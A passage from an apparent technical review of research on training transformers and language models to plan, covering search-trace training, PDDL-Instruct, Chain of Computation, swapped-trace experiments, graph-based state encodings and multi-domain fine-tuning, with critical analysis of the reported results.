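They also found a way to train the model without good example plans. In four domains, including Logistics and a different set of Blocksworld problems, their model first learned from the plans that LAMA found quickly, which are often much longer than necessary. It then wrote 200 plans for each of 2,000 training problems. A program combined the valid plans into a map of states and actions, looked for the shortest route to the goal, and used that route as a new training example. After 15 rounds, the average Blocksworld plan fell from 69 actions to 42,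 while coverage stayed above 99%. Each domain required about 6 million generated plans on top of the original 100,000 problems, and the training ran on dozens of graphics processors, whereas Fritzsche and colleagues used only one for each model.

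## Training on written-out search and state changes

Plansformer and PlanGPT learned from problems paired with finished plans. A finished plan leaves out the state after each action and the search's dead ends, so the model has to infer how the plan follows from the problem. Other researchers include this information in the training text. If the model learns more from each problem as a result, it should need fewer problems.

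### A run of A* as text

*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers from scratch on recordings of A\* searches. A\* is a search algorithm that can guarantee a shortest plan. It keeps a list of places it could explore next, called the frontier, and picks the one with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining.

Most of the experiments used mazes, where the estimate is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. In a 3×3 maze with the start at 0 2 and the goal at 1 0, the training text looks like this, with explanations added on the right:

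```
create 0 2 c0 c3    add the start: 0 steps taken, at least 3 to go
close  0 2 c0 c3    explore it
create 0 1 c1 c2    add its only open neighbour
close  0 1 c1 c2
create 0 0 c2 c1    two ways to continue
create 1 1 c2 c1
close  0 0 c2 c1    try the first
create 1 0 c3 c0    0 steps to go
close  1 0 c3 c0    goal reached
plan 0 2
plan 0 1
plan 0 0
plan 1 0
```

Lehnert and colleagues trained some models to write the whole text and others to write only the plan. No test maze appeared in the training set.

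With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the accuracy of the plan-only models dropped sharply, while that of the models trained on search traces stayed fairly high. A trace model found shortest paths more often than a larger plan-only model trained on ten times as many mazes. Enlarging the plan-only models, which ranged from 15 million to 175 million parameters, did not help much when the training set was small. The size of the trace models mattered only with the smallest training set, which had 50,000 mazes, still almost as many problems as PlanGPT used per domain.

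The trace models did better in both of these experiments, which used different scoring rules. In the first, a model had to reproduce A*'s output exactly, so a different route of the same length counted as wrong. In the second, each model wrote 64 answers per maze and succeeded if any of them contained a shortest path.

Lehnert and colleagues also tested models on Sokoban, using a 7×7 grid with two boxes. The table shows the percentage of 200 new puzzles that each model solved in at least one of 64 attempts.

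| Model | Parameters | Any valid plan | A shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| With search trace | 45 million | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Plan only | 175 million | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| With search trace | 175 million | 95.2 | 93.2 |
| Plan only | about 750 million | 96.5 | 92.2 |
| Searchformer | 45 million | 95.5 | 93.7 |

The traces helped much less here. At 175 million parameters, the model trained with traces found a shortest plan more often, but the model trained only on plans found a valid plan slightly more often.

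Searchformer, in the last row, is a trace model trained for three more rounds on its own output. In each round, the model generated 32 answers for every training puzzle. The shortest answer replaced the existing example if it was shorter than that example and ended in a shortest possible plan. Searchformer's final traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of the A* program it had learned from. It still isn't a faster planner than A*, because a neural network does far more computation to write one line of a trace than A* does to carry out that step.

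### PDDL-Instruct

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) uses written-out state changes instead of a written-out search. Its method, PDDL-Instruct, trains an existing LLM in two phases.

In the first phase, each example contains the PDDL domain, a problem, a plan and an explanation of why the plan is valid or invalid. For each action in order, the explanation lists the preconditions, checks them against the current state, gives the effects and writes out the next state. Some plans are deliberately invalid because a precondition is unmet, an effect is applied wrongly or the goal is never reached.

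In the second phase, the model writes its own plans in this style and VAL checks every step. The feedback is either binary (valid or invalid) or detailed, in which case it also identifies the precondition that failed. The model then trains on the checked steps, and the cycle repeats up to 10 or 15 times. Part of the training loss counts the facts on which the model's written state s differs from the correct state s′:

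d(s, s′) = |s \ s′| + |s′ \ s|

In the three-block problem from the first section, unstacking C from A makes A clear and leaves the hand full. If the model omits clear(A) and keeps handempty, it has made two errors, so d = 2. A count like this has no gradient with respect to the model's weights, and the paper's formulas do not show how the training overcomes this problem.

The table shows the percentage of test problems in each domain that Llama-3-8B, a small open model, solved without feedback during the test. Each domain had 100 test problems. The last two rows are for 15 cycles.

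| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| First phase only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
| Second phase only | 72 | 17 | 45 |
| Both, binary feedback | 89 | 49 | 72 |
| Both, detailed feedback | 94 | 64 | 79 |

The improvement over the untuned model is very large. Verma and colleagues report similar final scores for GPT-4 (91, 59 and 78), but OpenAI had not released GPT-4's weights, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers trained GPT-4 with their own loss.

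These results don't show whether explanations reduce the number of examples needed, because the paper doesn't include a model trained on the same problems and plans without explanations. It also doesn't give the size of its training set, but the settings suggest at least 1,600 examples. The first phase made five passes through the data and began with 500 warm-up updates of 16 examples each, so the estimate holds if training lasted longer than the warm-up.

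Of the two kinds of feedback, detailed feedback did better in all three domains with both models, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Knowing which precondition failed probably helped the models learn.

The explanations are not always right. One sample in the paper starts with A, B and C on the table and correctly rejects a plan for putting A on B and B on C. It then gives another plan, which is to pick up A, stack it on B, pick up B and stack it on C. That plan is also invalid, because B can't be picked up at the third step with A on top of it.

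### From 18,000 problems to 180

Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, measured how far they could cut the number of training problems. In their method, Chain of Computation, a small transformer plans one step at a time. It receives the current state and the goal, then writes the next move, the resulting state, and a pointer to the instruction it should read next. A program stores the text and passes the model only that instruction, without the earlier steps.

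Here is how the method would handle the three-block problem. Each list gives a stack from bottom to top, and the goal is always [C, B, A].

| Step | State the model receives | Move it writes | State it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [A, C], [B] | B | [A, C] |
| 2 | [A, C] | C | [A] |
| 3 | [A] | A | empty |
| 4 | empty | C | [C] |
| 5 | [C] | B | [C, B] |
| 6 | [C, B] | A | [C, B, A] |

The model unstacks every block and then builds the goal tower. Half of these moves are unnecessary because they pick up a block from the table and put it back.

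Each domain has its own model, trained from scratch. The Blocksworld model has about 25 million parameters. Its training problems had 5 to 40 blocks, with 500 problems for each of the 36 sizes, or 18,000 in total. Each problem with n blocks provides 2n separate training steps. Another test domain was the Pancake Puzzle, in which the planner sorts a stack of pancakes by size and may only flip some number of them from the top.

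The table shows the average percentage of new problems solved across sizes 6 to 40, with 50 test problems per size.

| Problems per size | Total problems | Total Blocksworld steps | Blocksworld, one starting stack | Blocksworld, several starting stacks | Pancake Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18,000 | 810,000 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 3,600 | 162,000 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| 50 | 1,800 | 81,000 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
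| 30 | 1,080 | 48,600 | 99.8 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| 10 | 360 | 16,200 | 90.6 | 74.4 | 66.6 |
| 5 | 180 | 8,100 | 64.3 | 54.2 | 47.6 |

With a single starting stack, the Blocksworld model made no mistakes when trained on 3,600 problems and failed on only 4 of 1,750 test problems when trained on 1,080. Performance on the Pancake Puzzle deteriorated sooner as the training set shrank. Futuhi and Sturtevant attribute this to the model having to learn how to reverse a list. A pancake problem also has only about half as many steps as a Blocksworld problem of the same size, so the model had fewer examples to learn from.

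Shorter training may explain part of the drop at the bottom of the table. The settings cap training at 100 passes through the data and 100,000 updates. If both limits applied, the Blocksworld models with 30 or more problems per size received the full 100,000 updates, while those with 10 per size received roughly 50,000 and those with 5 roughly 25,000. Longer training on the same 180 problems might have given a better result.

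Block names may also have caused some of the failures. With 10 training problems per size and one starting stack, the model solved 86% of the problems with 38 blocks and none with 39. A plan for 39 blocks is hardly longer than one for 38, but if the blocks are numbered in order, as in the paper's examples, block 39 appeared in only 20 of the 360 training problems. The model probably hadn't learned to handle that name. Futuhi and Sturtevant confirm that the model fails on block numbers it has never seen and can't solve problems larger than those in training, so all the scores in the table are for interpolation.

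The training data was also easy to learn from because a fixed method for each domain generated it. Taking a tower apart means deleting the last item of a list, and building one means copying the next item from the goal. The model has to learn to perform these operations reliably, but not to discover the method or search for a plan.

Tower of Hanoi is an extreme case. In one version, the program kept a stack of unfinished instructions and always gave the model the top one. Puzzles with up to 20 disks involve at most 234 different instructions, and the model trained on 85% of them, or fewer than 200 examples. It then solved every puzzle up to the 20-disk one, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

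### Does writing out the state help?

One explanation for these results is that a model doesn't have to keep track of each state internally if it writes the state down. To write the 30th action of an ordinary plan, a model has to account for the previous 29. In Chain of Computation, it reads the current state and makes one change.

A model that writes out each state still has to work it out by applying the transition function, and a mistake carries over into the next step. With both phases and detailed feedback, Llama-3-8B failed on 36% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, and Verma and colleagues classify about a third of these failures as wrongly applied effects.

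Chain of Computation also makes a second change, which is to hide everything except the current instruction. Futuhi and Sturtevant argue that this matters because irrelevant text distracts the model. Suppose that the model makes an error at any one step with probability ε, and that a later step accidentally corrects an error with probability at most c. For very long plans, they prove that the probability of failure is at least

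ε / (c + ε)

In their analysis, if the old text stays in context, ε rises with every step until the model does no better than chance. But this result assumes a simplified transformer that never gets better at ignoring old text. Lehnert and colleagues' models had all their earlier output in context and still reproduced traces thousands of tokens long without error for more than 90% of the test mazes, so at those lengths the old text can't have interfered much.

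The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to train models on the same Blocksworld problems with and without the written states, and with and without the old text. Futuhi and Sturtevant do not report such a comparison. Their low problem counts show that the whole method works, but not how much the written states contribute.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The strongest reason to doubt that models learn from the content of the written-out steps comes from Kambhampati's group. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) repeated the A* experiment with a larger model, of about 380 million parameters, and 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells. They then trained another model on the same mazes and plans, but paired each maze with the search trace of another maze chosen at random. These swapped traces have the right format but describe the wrong walls, start and goal.

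The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes solved. A dash marks a combination missing from the main results.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Plan only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Cave-like | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Cave-like | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |
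| Random walls | Without loops | – | 40.8 | 45.8 |

With the same number of examples, correct and swapped traces both raised accuracy from 10% to about 80%, and the swapped traces did better in every row. The benefit therefore can't have depended on the trace describing the right maze.

The correct-trace model may have been weaker than it needed to be. It solved 56% of the mazes with random walls, the kind Lehnert and colleagues used. Their trace models reproduced A*'s whole output for more than 90% of test mazes, though those mazes may have been a different size. Better training might have narrowed the gap, but it would not explain why swapped traces helped at all.

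There are at least two possible explanations. A transformer does some computation for every token it writes, so a long trace gives it more computation to work out the plan, whatever the trace contains. Even a trace from the wrong maze contains correct general information, such as which coordinates are next to each other. Replacing the trace with meaningless filler could separate these explanations, because filler provides the extra computation without the information.

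Another experiment helps explain why correct traces can be worse. Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of swapped traces in a set of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped a few, then rose as they swapped more, until it matched or exceeded the original level. *Position* (2025), a paper that objects to describing such text as "thinking", suggests that the model benefits from a consistent pattern, whatever it means. The results fit a model that learns how much to rely on its trace. Such a model can ignore traces that are always irrelevant and rely on traces that are always correct, though a mistake in the trace may then spoil the plan. A mixture would be worst because the model couldn't distinguish which kind it was writing.

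Valmeekam and colleagues also report "a pronounced lack of correlation" between valid plans and valid traces. This is an exaggeration for familiar mazes without loops, where 97.7% of the correct-trace model's valid plans came with a fully valid trace. The connection was weaker elsewhere. Further training the random-wall model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of valid plans with a valid trace from 81.1% to 43.4%. A trace that looks like A* is therefore poor evidence that the model found its plan by running A*.

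This result should not be generalized to all written states. The walls of a maze never move, so the model only has to track its current position, and the map remains in its input. In Blocksworld, most actions change which later actions are permitted. In Chain of Computation, the state that the model writes is the only description of the blocks it receives at the next step, so if it wrote the state from another problem, the rest of the plan would be wrong. Whether PDDL-Instruct needs correct explanations is an open question, since its model still has the original problem in its input while it writes.

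Futuhi and Sturtevant's own maze experiment shows how much the setup matters. They trained a model of about 12 million parameters to carry out depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then backs up. After training on 12,000 searches in 120 mazes without loops, the model failed on only one of 450 searches in new mazes of up to 31×31 cells. Valmeekam and colleagues' correct-trace model was trained on over four thousand times as many mazes and failed on a fifth of its tests. But the smaller model's task was much easier, because a program kept the list of unexplored paths and the input marked the current cell and its neighbours as the only places that could change.

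### The cost in tokens

Training on traces reduces the number of problems a model needs but makes each example much longer. In the 3×3 maze above, the plan takes 12 tokens and the search another 45. In Lehnert and colleagues' experiments, traces made the output 10 to 100 times longer. If a trace model needs a tenth as many mazes, it therefore trains on one to ten times as much output text as the plan-only model. Longer texts also take disproportionately more compute, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones.

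Long traces can also restrict the choice of problems. Some of the Sokoban traces had almost 100,000 tokens, and Lehnert and colleagues left out every puzzle whose trace had more than 10,000 because of memory limits. This removed the puzzles that required the most search.

The same conversion makes Chain of Computation look less data-efficient. For a problem with n blocks in one starting stack, the problem and its plan together contain 4n block names. The step-by-step version repeats the goal and the current state in every input and output, so it contains 6n² + 2n. With 40 blocks, that is 9,680 names instead of 160. The 1,080 training problems that were enough for 99.8% contain about 4 million block names, as many as roughly 45,000 problems with only their plans. PlanGPT's 63,000 problems per domain seem less excessive by comparison, although Chain of Computation's short inputs do reduce the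 computation needed for attention.

Needing fewer training problems is still an advantage when each one takes a long time to solve. Fast Downward spent about 10 seconds on each of Plansformer's training problems, and recording a search adds little to the time it takes to run. For Blocksworld and small mazes, though, a program can generate solved problems with very little compute, and most of the compute goes into training on the text. The model also has to write out the working every time it plans, so it keeps using extra compute after training.

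## Predicting the next state from nine training problems

Chain of Computation writes out every state as text, which makes its training examples long and requires the model to learn each block's name. Gupta and colleagues instead describe a state as a fixed-length list of counts, without names. Their model takes the counts for the current state and predicts the counts for the next one. They trained it on the same small problems as SymT, including nine in Blocksworld. Their best version solved 50% of the larger Blocksworld problems, compared with 13% for SymT.

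### Turning a state into a list of counts

The method first represents the state and the goal as a graph. Every object is a node, and so is every fact that is true now or that the goal requires. A line joins each fact to each of its objects and is labelled with the object's position in the fact, so on(C, A) has a line labelled 1 to C and one labelled 2 to A.

Each node then gets a label, called its "colour". All blocks start with the colour "object". A fact's colour combines its predicate with one of three statuses: true and required by the goal, required but not yet true, or true but not required.

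A procedure that Weisfeiler and Leman published in 1968 refines these colours. In each round, every node v gets a new colour that depends on its old one and on its neighbours:

c′(v) = Hash(c(v), {{(c(u), ℓ(u, v)) : u is a neighbour of v}})

Here ℓ(u, v) is the label on the line between u and v, the double braces mean that repeated entries count separately, and Hash gives each combination its own colour.

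In the three-block problem from the first section, C is on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. After one round, each block's colour represents its current position and its place in the goal. C is clear and on another block, and it still needs a block on top of it. A is on the table with a block on top of it, and it belongs somewhere else. B is clear and on the table, and it belongs on one block and underneath another. The three blocks now have different colours, although the procedure never used their names.

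Gupta and colleagues run two rounds and count how often each colour occurs. The counts form a vector, φ(s), with one entry for each colour that appears in the training problems, so its length depends on the training set and not on the size of the problem. The vector has 172 entries in Blocksworld, 302 in Gripper, 138 in Visitall and 552 in Logistics. (An appendix gives other lengths, such as 587 for Blocksworld, but the reported size of the neural network fits 172.) Renaming the blocks or reordering the facts doesn't change the counts, so the model doesn't need SymT's extra training to ignore these differences.

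### One step of a plan

The model receives the vectors for the current state and the goal, and predicts how the state vector will change:

φ̂(sₜ₊₁) = φ(sₜ) + f(φ(sₜ), φ(g))

The learned part, f, predicts the change in the vector instead of the whole next vector, which is called residual prediction. This suits planning because an action usually leaves most facts unchanged, and a count carries over automatically when the model predicts no change for it. Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted vector and the vector of the actual next state in an example plan.

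A list of predicted counts is not yet a state, and it may not match any state exactly. A program therefore uses the PDDL rules to find every permitted action, works out the state after each one, and chooses the state whose vector is nearest to the prediction:

sₜ₊₁ = argmin ‖φ(s′) − φ̂(sₜ₊₁)‖, over all states s′ that one permitted action can reach

At the start of the three-block problem, the only permitted actions are unstacking C from A and picking up B. The table shows the counts for the starting colours, with made-up predictions.

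| Colour | Now | Predicted change | Prediction | After unstack(C, A) | After pick-up(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| on, true but not required | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| on, required but not true | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| ontable | 2 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 1 |
| clear | 2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| holding | 0 | +0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| handempty | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

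The prediction is 0.33 away from the state after unstacking C and 1.45 away from the state after picking up B, so the program unstacks C. It then computes the new state with the true rules and gets the next prediction from the model. In the experiments, the program kept the three best partial plans at each step and stopped after 100 actions or ten actions per object, whichever was more.

### How much data nine problems contain

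Gupta and colleagues used the same training problems as SymT: 9 in Blocksworld, 4 in Gripper, 12 in Logistics and 207 in Visitall. SymT could start from any reachable state, but they used only the states along one plan per problem.

This is very little data. The largest Blocksworld training problems have seven blocks, and a shortest plan for seven blocks has at most 24 actions, so the nine plans contain at most 216 actions. The Gripper problems have 2, 4, 6 and 8 balls. If the robot starts in the same room as the balls, their shortest plans have 5, 11, 17 and 23 actions, or 56 in total. The number of problems therefore reflects the real amount of data much more closely here than it did for SymT.

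Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds of model for f. The first, XGBoost, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and uses only the current state and the goal as input. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that also keeps a memory of earlier states.

The LSTM has between 1.2 and 2.1 million parameters, depending on the domain, and XGBoost has between 128,000 and 819,000 tree nodes. Gupta and colleagues estimate that SymT has 25 to 35 million parameters, but Fritzsche and colleagues report 16 million for the version that writes plans. The LSTM is therefore about 8 to 14 times smaller than SymT, not 30 times smaller as Gupta and colleagues calculate. All of Gupta and colleagues' experiments together took about an hour on one graphics processor, while each SymT model trained for up to 12 hours.

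### Success on larger problems

The next table gives the percentage of larger problems solved. "Change" means residual prediction, and "whole" means predicting the entire next vector. The last two columns show the best results for SymT and the retrained PlanGPT across the different ways of producing plans.

| Test problems | XGBoost, change | XGBoost, whole | LSTM, change | LSTM, whole | SymT | PlanGPT |
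|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 9–17 blocks (20) | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| Gripper, 12–42 balls (16) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 42 | 79 | 0 |
| Visitall, 24–121 cells (219) | 100 | 15 | 62 | 72 | 64 | 2 |
| Logistics, 7–15 goals (18) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Gupta and colleagues' paper, the text does not always agree with the table. In one sentence, they write that residual prediction lowered the LSTM's Gripper score from 25% to 17%, but the table shows a drop from 42% to 25%, and they use 42% elsewhere in the text. They also write that Plansformer solved none of the larger problems, but the table shows that it solved 10% in Blocksworld, or two of the 20.

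The Blocksworld result is promising but imprecise. XGBoost solved 10 of 20 problems, so its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The table shows no variation between its three runs, but all three used the same 20 problems, so their agreement doesn't narrow that range. XGBoost is probably better than SymT, which solved 3 of 20. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

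However, that calculation doesn't account for how the best version was chosen. Gupta and colleagues tested four versions with these vectors and compared the best one in each domain with SymT. Anyone using the method on a new domain would have to choose a version before seeing the test results. In Blocksworld, XGBoost solved all three validation problems when it predicted the whole vector and only two when it predicted the change. Choosing by validation score would therefore have selected the version that solved 25% of the larger problems.

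No single version is consistently better than SymT. XGBoost with residual prediction solved half of the larger Blocksworld problems and all the Visitall ones, but it failed on every Gripper problem, even those with three, five or seven balls. SymT's best scores also come from different ways of producing plans.

The Visitall result comes from 219 problems, so chance is not a concern. However, the limits on plan length differed. On a grid of 121 cells, Gupta and colleagues allowed 1,210 moves. Fritzsche and colleagues stopped SymT after 500 tokens, which is about 166 moves if each move takes three tokens. Since the robot needs at least 120 moves to visit every cell, SymT could make few detours. The higher limit can't be the main reason for XGBoost's success, because the version that predicted the whole vector had the same limit and solved only 15% of the problems. But the difference in limits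 makes the comparison with SymT less informative.

Gupta and colleagues also ran Fast Downward for up to 60 seconds per problem. It solved 60% of the larger problems in Blocksworld, 13% in Gripper, 50% in Visitall and 26% in Logistics. They set it to look for the shortest plans, so although the learned models beat it in Gripper and Visitall, they aren't necessarily better than classical planners.

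### Where the counts stop working

The vectors have the same length for problems of every size, but larger problems can contain colours that didn't occur in training. The vectors have no entries for these colours, so the model gets no information about them. Gupta and colleagues don't discuss how often this happens.

The method did well in Blocksworld and Visitall, the two domains where each object takes part in a limited number of facts, however large the problem. A block can have at most one block directly on top of it and one directly below it, and a cell in Visitall has at most four neighbours. Small problems can therefore contain most of the local arrangements that occur in large ones. In Gripper, by contrast, a room's colour depends on exactly how many balls it contains. A room with 12 balls has a different colour from a room with 8, and the training problems had no room with 12. Locations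 in Logistics have the same problem, because any number of packages can be in one place.

This may also explain why XGBoost failed in Gripper even on small problems. The colour of the destination room depends on the total number of balls that belong there. That number was always even in training, but the small test problems had three, five or seven balls. Gupta and colleagues instead attribute the failure to Gripper requiring a memory of earlier states, but the current state already contains everything a planner needs to choose the next action. For example, if the robot is in the first room with a free gripper and there are balls left, it should pick one up. Memory may have helped the LSTM compensate for what was missing from the vector.

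Running only two rounds also limits the information in the colours. After two rounds, the colour of on(A, B) reflects the other facts about A and B, but nothing further down the tower. If the bottom block of a tall tower is wrong, every block above it has to move, even those already on the right block. The counts show that some tower has a wrong bottom block, but not necessarily which one.

More rounds would not help in some Logistics problems. Suppose two cities each have an airport and an office, with a package, a truck and a plane at each airport. In one problem, each package has to go to the office in its own city, so a truck can deliver it. In another, each package has to go to the office in the other city, so it needs a plane first. In both problems, each package starts at an airport and has to reach an office, and the two cities have the same layout, so corresponding nodes get the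 same colours however many rounds the procedure runs. The two problems therefore have identical vectors, and a model given only these vectors must make the same prediction for both.

That limitation alone can't explain why every model failed on all the larger Logistics problems. The LSTM solved 85% of the small ones, which had two or four goals, whereas the best PlanGPT and SymT scores were 44% and 26%. Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures on larger problems to how trucks, planes and packages depend on one another. The 12 training plans may also have included too few of the situations that arise when many packages need delivering.

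### What the model learns and what the program supplies

The model f receives the goal but no action, and predicts the state the example plan would reach next. The paper calls f a learned transition model and credits its success to "learning the domain physics", but a transition function needs an action as input. The model has learned which state to move to next more than what each action does. The program gets the effects of the actions from the PDDL rules.

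The method relies heavily on those rules when it writes a plan. They exclude every forbidden action, which in Visitall leaves at most four neighbouring cells to choose from at each step. They also prevent the model's errors from accumulating, because each prediction starts from the true state. Planning would be much harder if the model had to continue from its own predicted counts.

This leaves the paper's main claim untested, although the comparison is still fair in this respect because the filtered and restarted versions of SymT and PlanGPT had the same kind of help. The clearest test would be to train another model on the same vectors and plans to choose directly between the permitted actions. If it did equally well, predicting the next state would not be the source of the improvement.

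The evidence that the graph encoding matters is much stronger. Gupta and colleagues trained the same models on a simpler encoding with one number per object. In Blocksworld, the number is 0 for a block on the table, −1 for a block in the hand and j for a block on block j. This encoding depends on the order of the blocks, and the places reserved for blocks 8 to 17 contain only a filler value during training. With this encoding, the models solved none of the larger Blocksworld problems, at most 4% in Gripper and at most 16% in Visitall.

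Gupta and colleagues overstate the contrast with older trained planners when they write that PlanGPT and Plansformer failed "despite being trained on thousands of instances". Plansformer was trained on that many, but the PlanGPT scores come from a version that Fritzsche and colleagues retrained on the same small problems. The comparison doesn't include the original PlanGPT, which was trained on 63,000 problems per domain.

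### Graph networks that score the next state

Other researchers had already trained compact models on small problems and applied them to larger ones. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022) used a graph neural network (GNN) that gives every state a single number, V(s). To plan, a program tries each permitted action and chooses the one that leads to the state with the lowest number. Gupta and colleagues use a similar decoding method, but their model predicts a whole vector and the program looks for the nearest match.

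A simple example shows how such a score can work for problems of any size. Suppose that the goal is to clear block A and leave the hand empty. Let n be the number of blocks above A, and let H be 1 if the hand is holding a block and 0 otherwise. Then

V = 2n + H

gives the number of actions still needed. With three blocks above A, the score is 6. Unstacking the top block lowers it to 5, and putting that block on the table lowers it to 4. The same formula works for three blocks or three hundred, so a model that learns it from small problems can solve large ones too.

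The network has to learn which features of a state to count. It keeps a list of numbers for each object and, in every layer, updates each list with information from objects that appear in the same facts. After the last layer, it combines the lists into one score, V(s), for the state s. To train it without example plans, Ståhlberg and colleagues reduced the difference between V(s) and 1 + V(s′), where s′ is the best next state. If goal states score 0 and the two values are equal in every other state, each step along the chosen path brings the goal one action closer.

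These networks can't distinguish states that the Weisfeiler–Leman procedure can't, so they have the same difficulty with the two Logistics problems above. Ståhlberg and colleagues found that adding facts to the states made some domains with this problem solvable. In Logistics, for example, such a fact could record that a package is already in the city where it belongs. In a later paper, *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2023), they used reinforcement learning to train networks to judge moves from one state to the next. They attribute the remaining failures to the same limits on what graph networks can express, and to the conflict between finding short plans and finding a method that works for every problem.

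In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) measured how far a network of this kind can extrapolate. They trained a separate model for each domain on the smallest problems, with up to 100 problems per size and shortest plans from Fast Downward. In most domains they used eight sizes, for a total of at most 800 problems. They then tested on increasingly large problems until coverage fell below 30% at two sizes in a row.

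| Domain | Objects in training problems | Largest size reached |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 7–14 | 59 |
| Gripper | 8–15 | 74 |
| Visitall | 4–49 | 484 |
| Logistics | 8–15 | 29 |

Coverage in Blocksworld was usually well above the 30% threshold, averaging about 89% across sizes up to 59. Gros and colleagues generated enough problems at every size to estimate coverage to within five percentage points with 90% confidence. This takes roughly 270 problems per size when coverage is about 50%, whereas Gupta and colleagues had 20 for all their larger Blocksworld sizes combined. The limits on plan length were also stricter. In Visitall, the network was allowed at most 598 moves for a grid of 484 cells.

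These results show that a small model trained on one domain need not fail in Gripper and Logistics. The graph networks had far more training problems, and larger ones, so they may not learn more from each example. One likely reason they avoided these failures is that a graph network combines learned numbers instead of giving each number of balls its own colour. Gros and colleagues' networks also had 30 layers, so information could travel much further along a tower than in two rounds of colouring.

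Performance depended heavily on which version of the trained network was kept. Gros and colleagues saved the network after every pass through the training data, then picked one version. The version that solved the most problems in a small fixed validation set reached only 24 blocks in Blocksworld. When they instead kept testing on new, larger problems for as long as the network could solve enough of them, the version they picked reached 59. Both versions came from the same training run. The larger validation problems didn't need example plans, because a program only had to check whether the network reached the goal.

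Researchers have since added some search to these networks. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) builds on a method that lets the network choose between states several actions ahead. It reduces the computation needed by encoding the whole tree of possible next states together.

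## Fine-tuning on ten domains and testing on new ones

Most of the trained planners so far learned one domain each. Someone with a new kind of problem would have to collect examples and train again, as Pallagani and colleagues did with Plansformer. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested whether training a language model on many domains removes this need. Their model solved 82.9% of new problems from the ten domains it was trained on, but none of 500 problems from two other domains.

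### One model for ten domains

Belcamino and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. For each domain, a program generated 4,000 problems, the classical planner Probe solved them, and VAL checked the plans. The model received the full PDDL domain and problem files, so it could in principle read the rules of a domain it had never seen.

The paper describes this as fine-tuning on 40,000 examples, but a fifth of them were for validation, so the model trained on about 3,200 per domain. The table shows the percentage of 100 new problems it solved in each domain. The first three columns of results are for one, two and three passes through the training data, and the last three are for variants of the method.

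| Domain | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | Renamed symbols | Short notation | VAL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 99 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Spanner | 58 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Ferry | 84 | 95 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Maintenance | 86 | 94 | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Childsnack | 80 | 89 | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Blocksworld | 96 | 50 | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
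| Transport | 27 | 79 | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Parking | 10 | 50 | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 6 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Average | 62.0 | 75.2 | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |

With the same number of examples, the model reached 100% in Floortile and 16% in Satellite, so the number of examples alone is a poor predictor of how well a model will do. Satellite can be learned from 4,000 examples, since the model in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* solved 99% of its Satellite problems after training on that many. However, that model had four times as many parameters, and its plans had at most 16 actions. Belcamino and colleagues don't report the lengths of their plans, so their Satellite problems may have been larger.

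The model solved 96% of the Blocksworld problems after one training pass, 50% after two and 90% after three. Belcamino and colleagues trained each version only once, so a large change in one domain may be due more to when training stopped than to the method.

### Renamed symbols and shorter plans

One variant replaced every name in the domain, problem and plan with an arbitrary symbol such as *a_0* or *p_3*, using different replacements for each problem. During training, the share of renamed problems rose gradually from none to all. The average score fell from 82.9% to 71.4%.

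Another variant removed the word END after the plan, along with each action's time stamp and brackets, so that "00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2)" became "move truck1 depot1 depot2". A program restored the full notation before VAL checked the plan. The average fell to 72.2%, although the shorter notation did not change what the plans meant.

With both renamed symbols and the short notation, nearly all of the drop came from one domain, although Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the model is very sensitive to superficial form. With renamed symbols, Maintenance fell from 98% to 0%, while the average of the other nine domains fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%. With the short notation, Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%, and the average of the other nine fell from 82.1% to 79.8%. The Blocksworld drop may be another swing like those during ordinary training. Blocksworld is learnable in the short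 notation, because the variant with VAL as the reward used the same notation and solved 92%.

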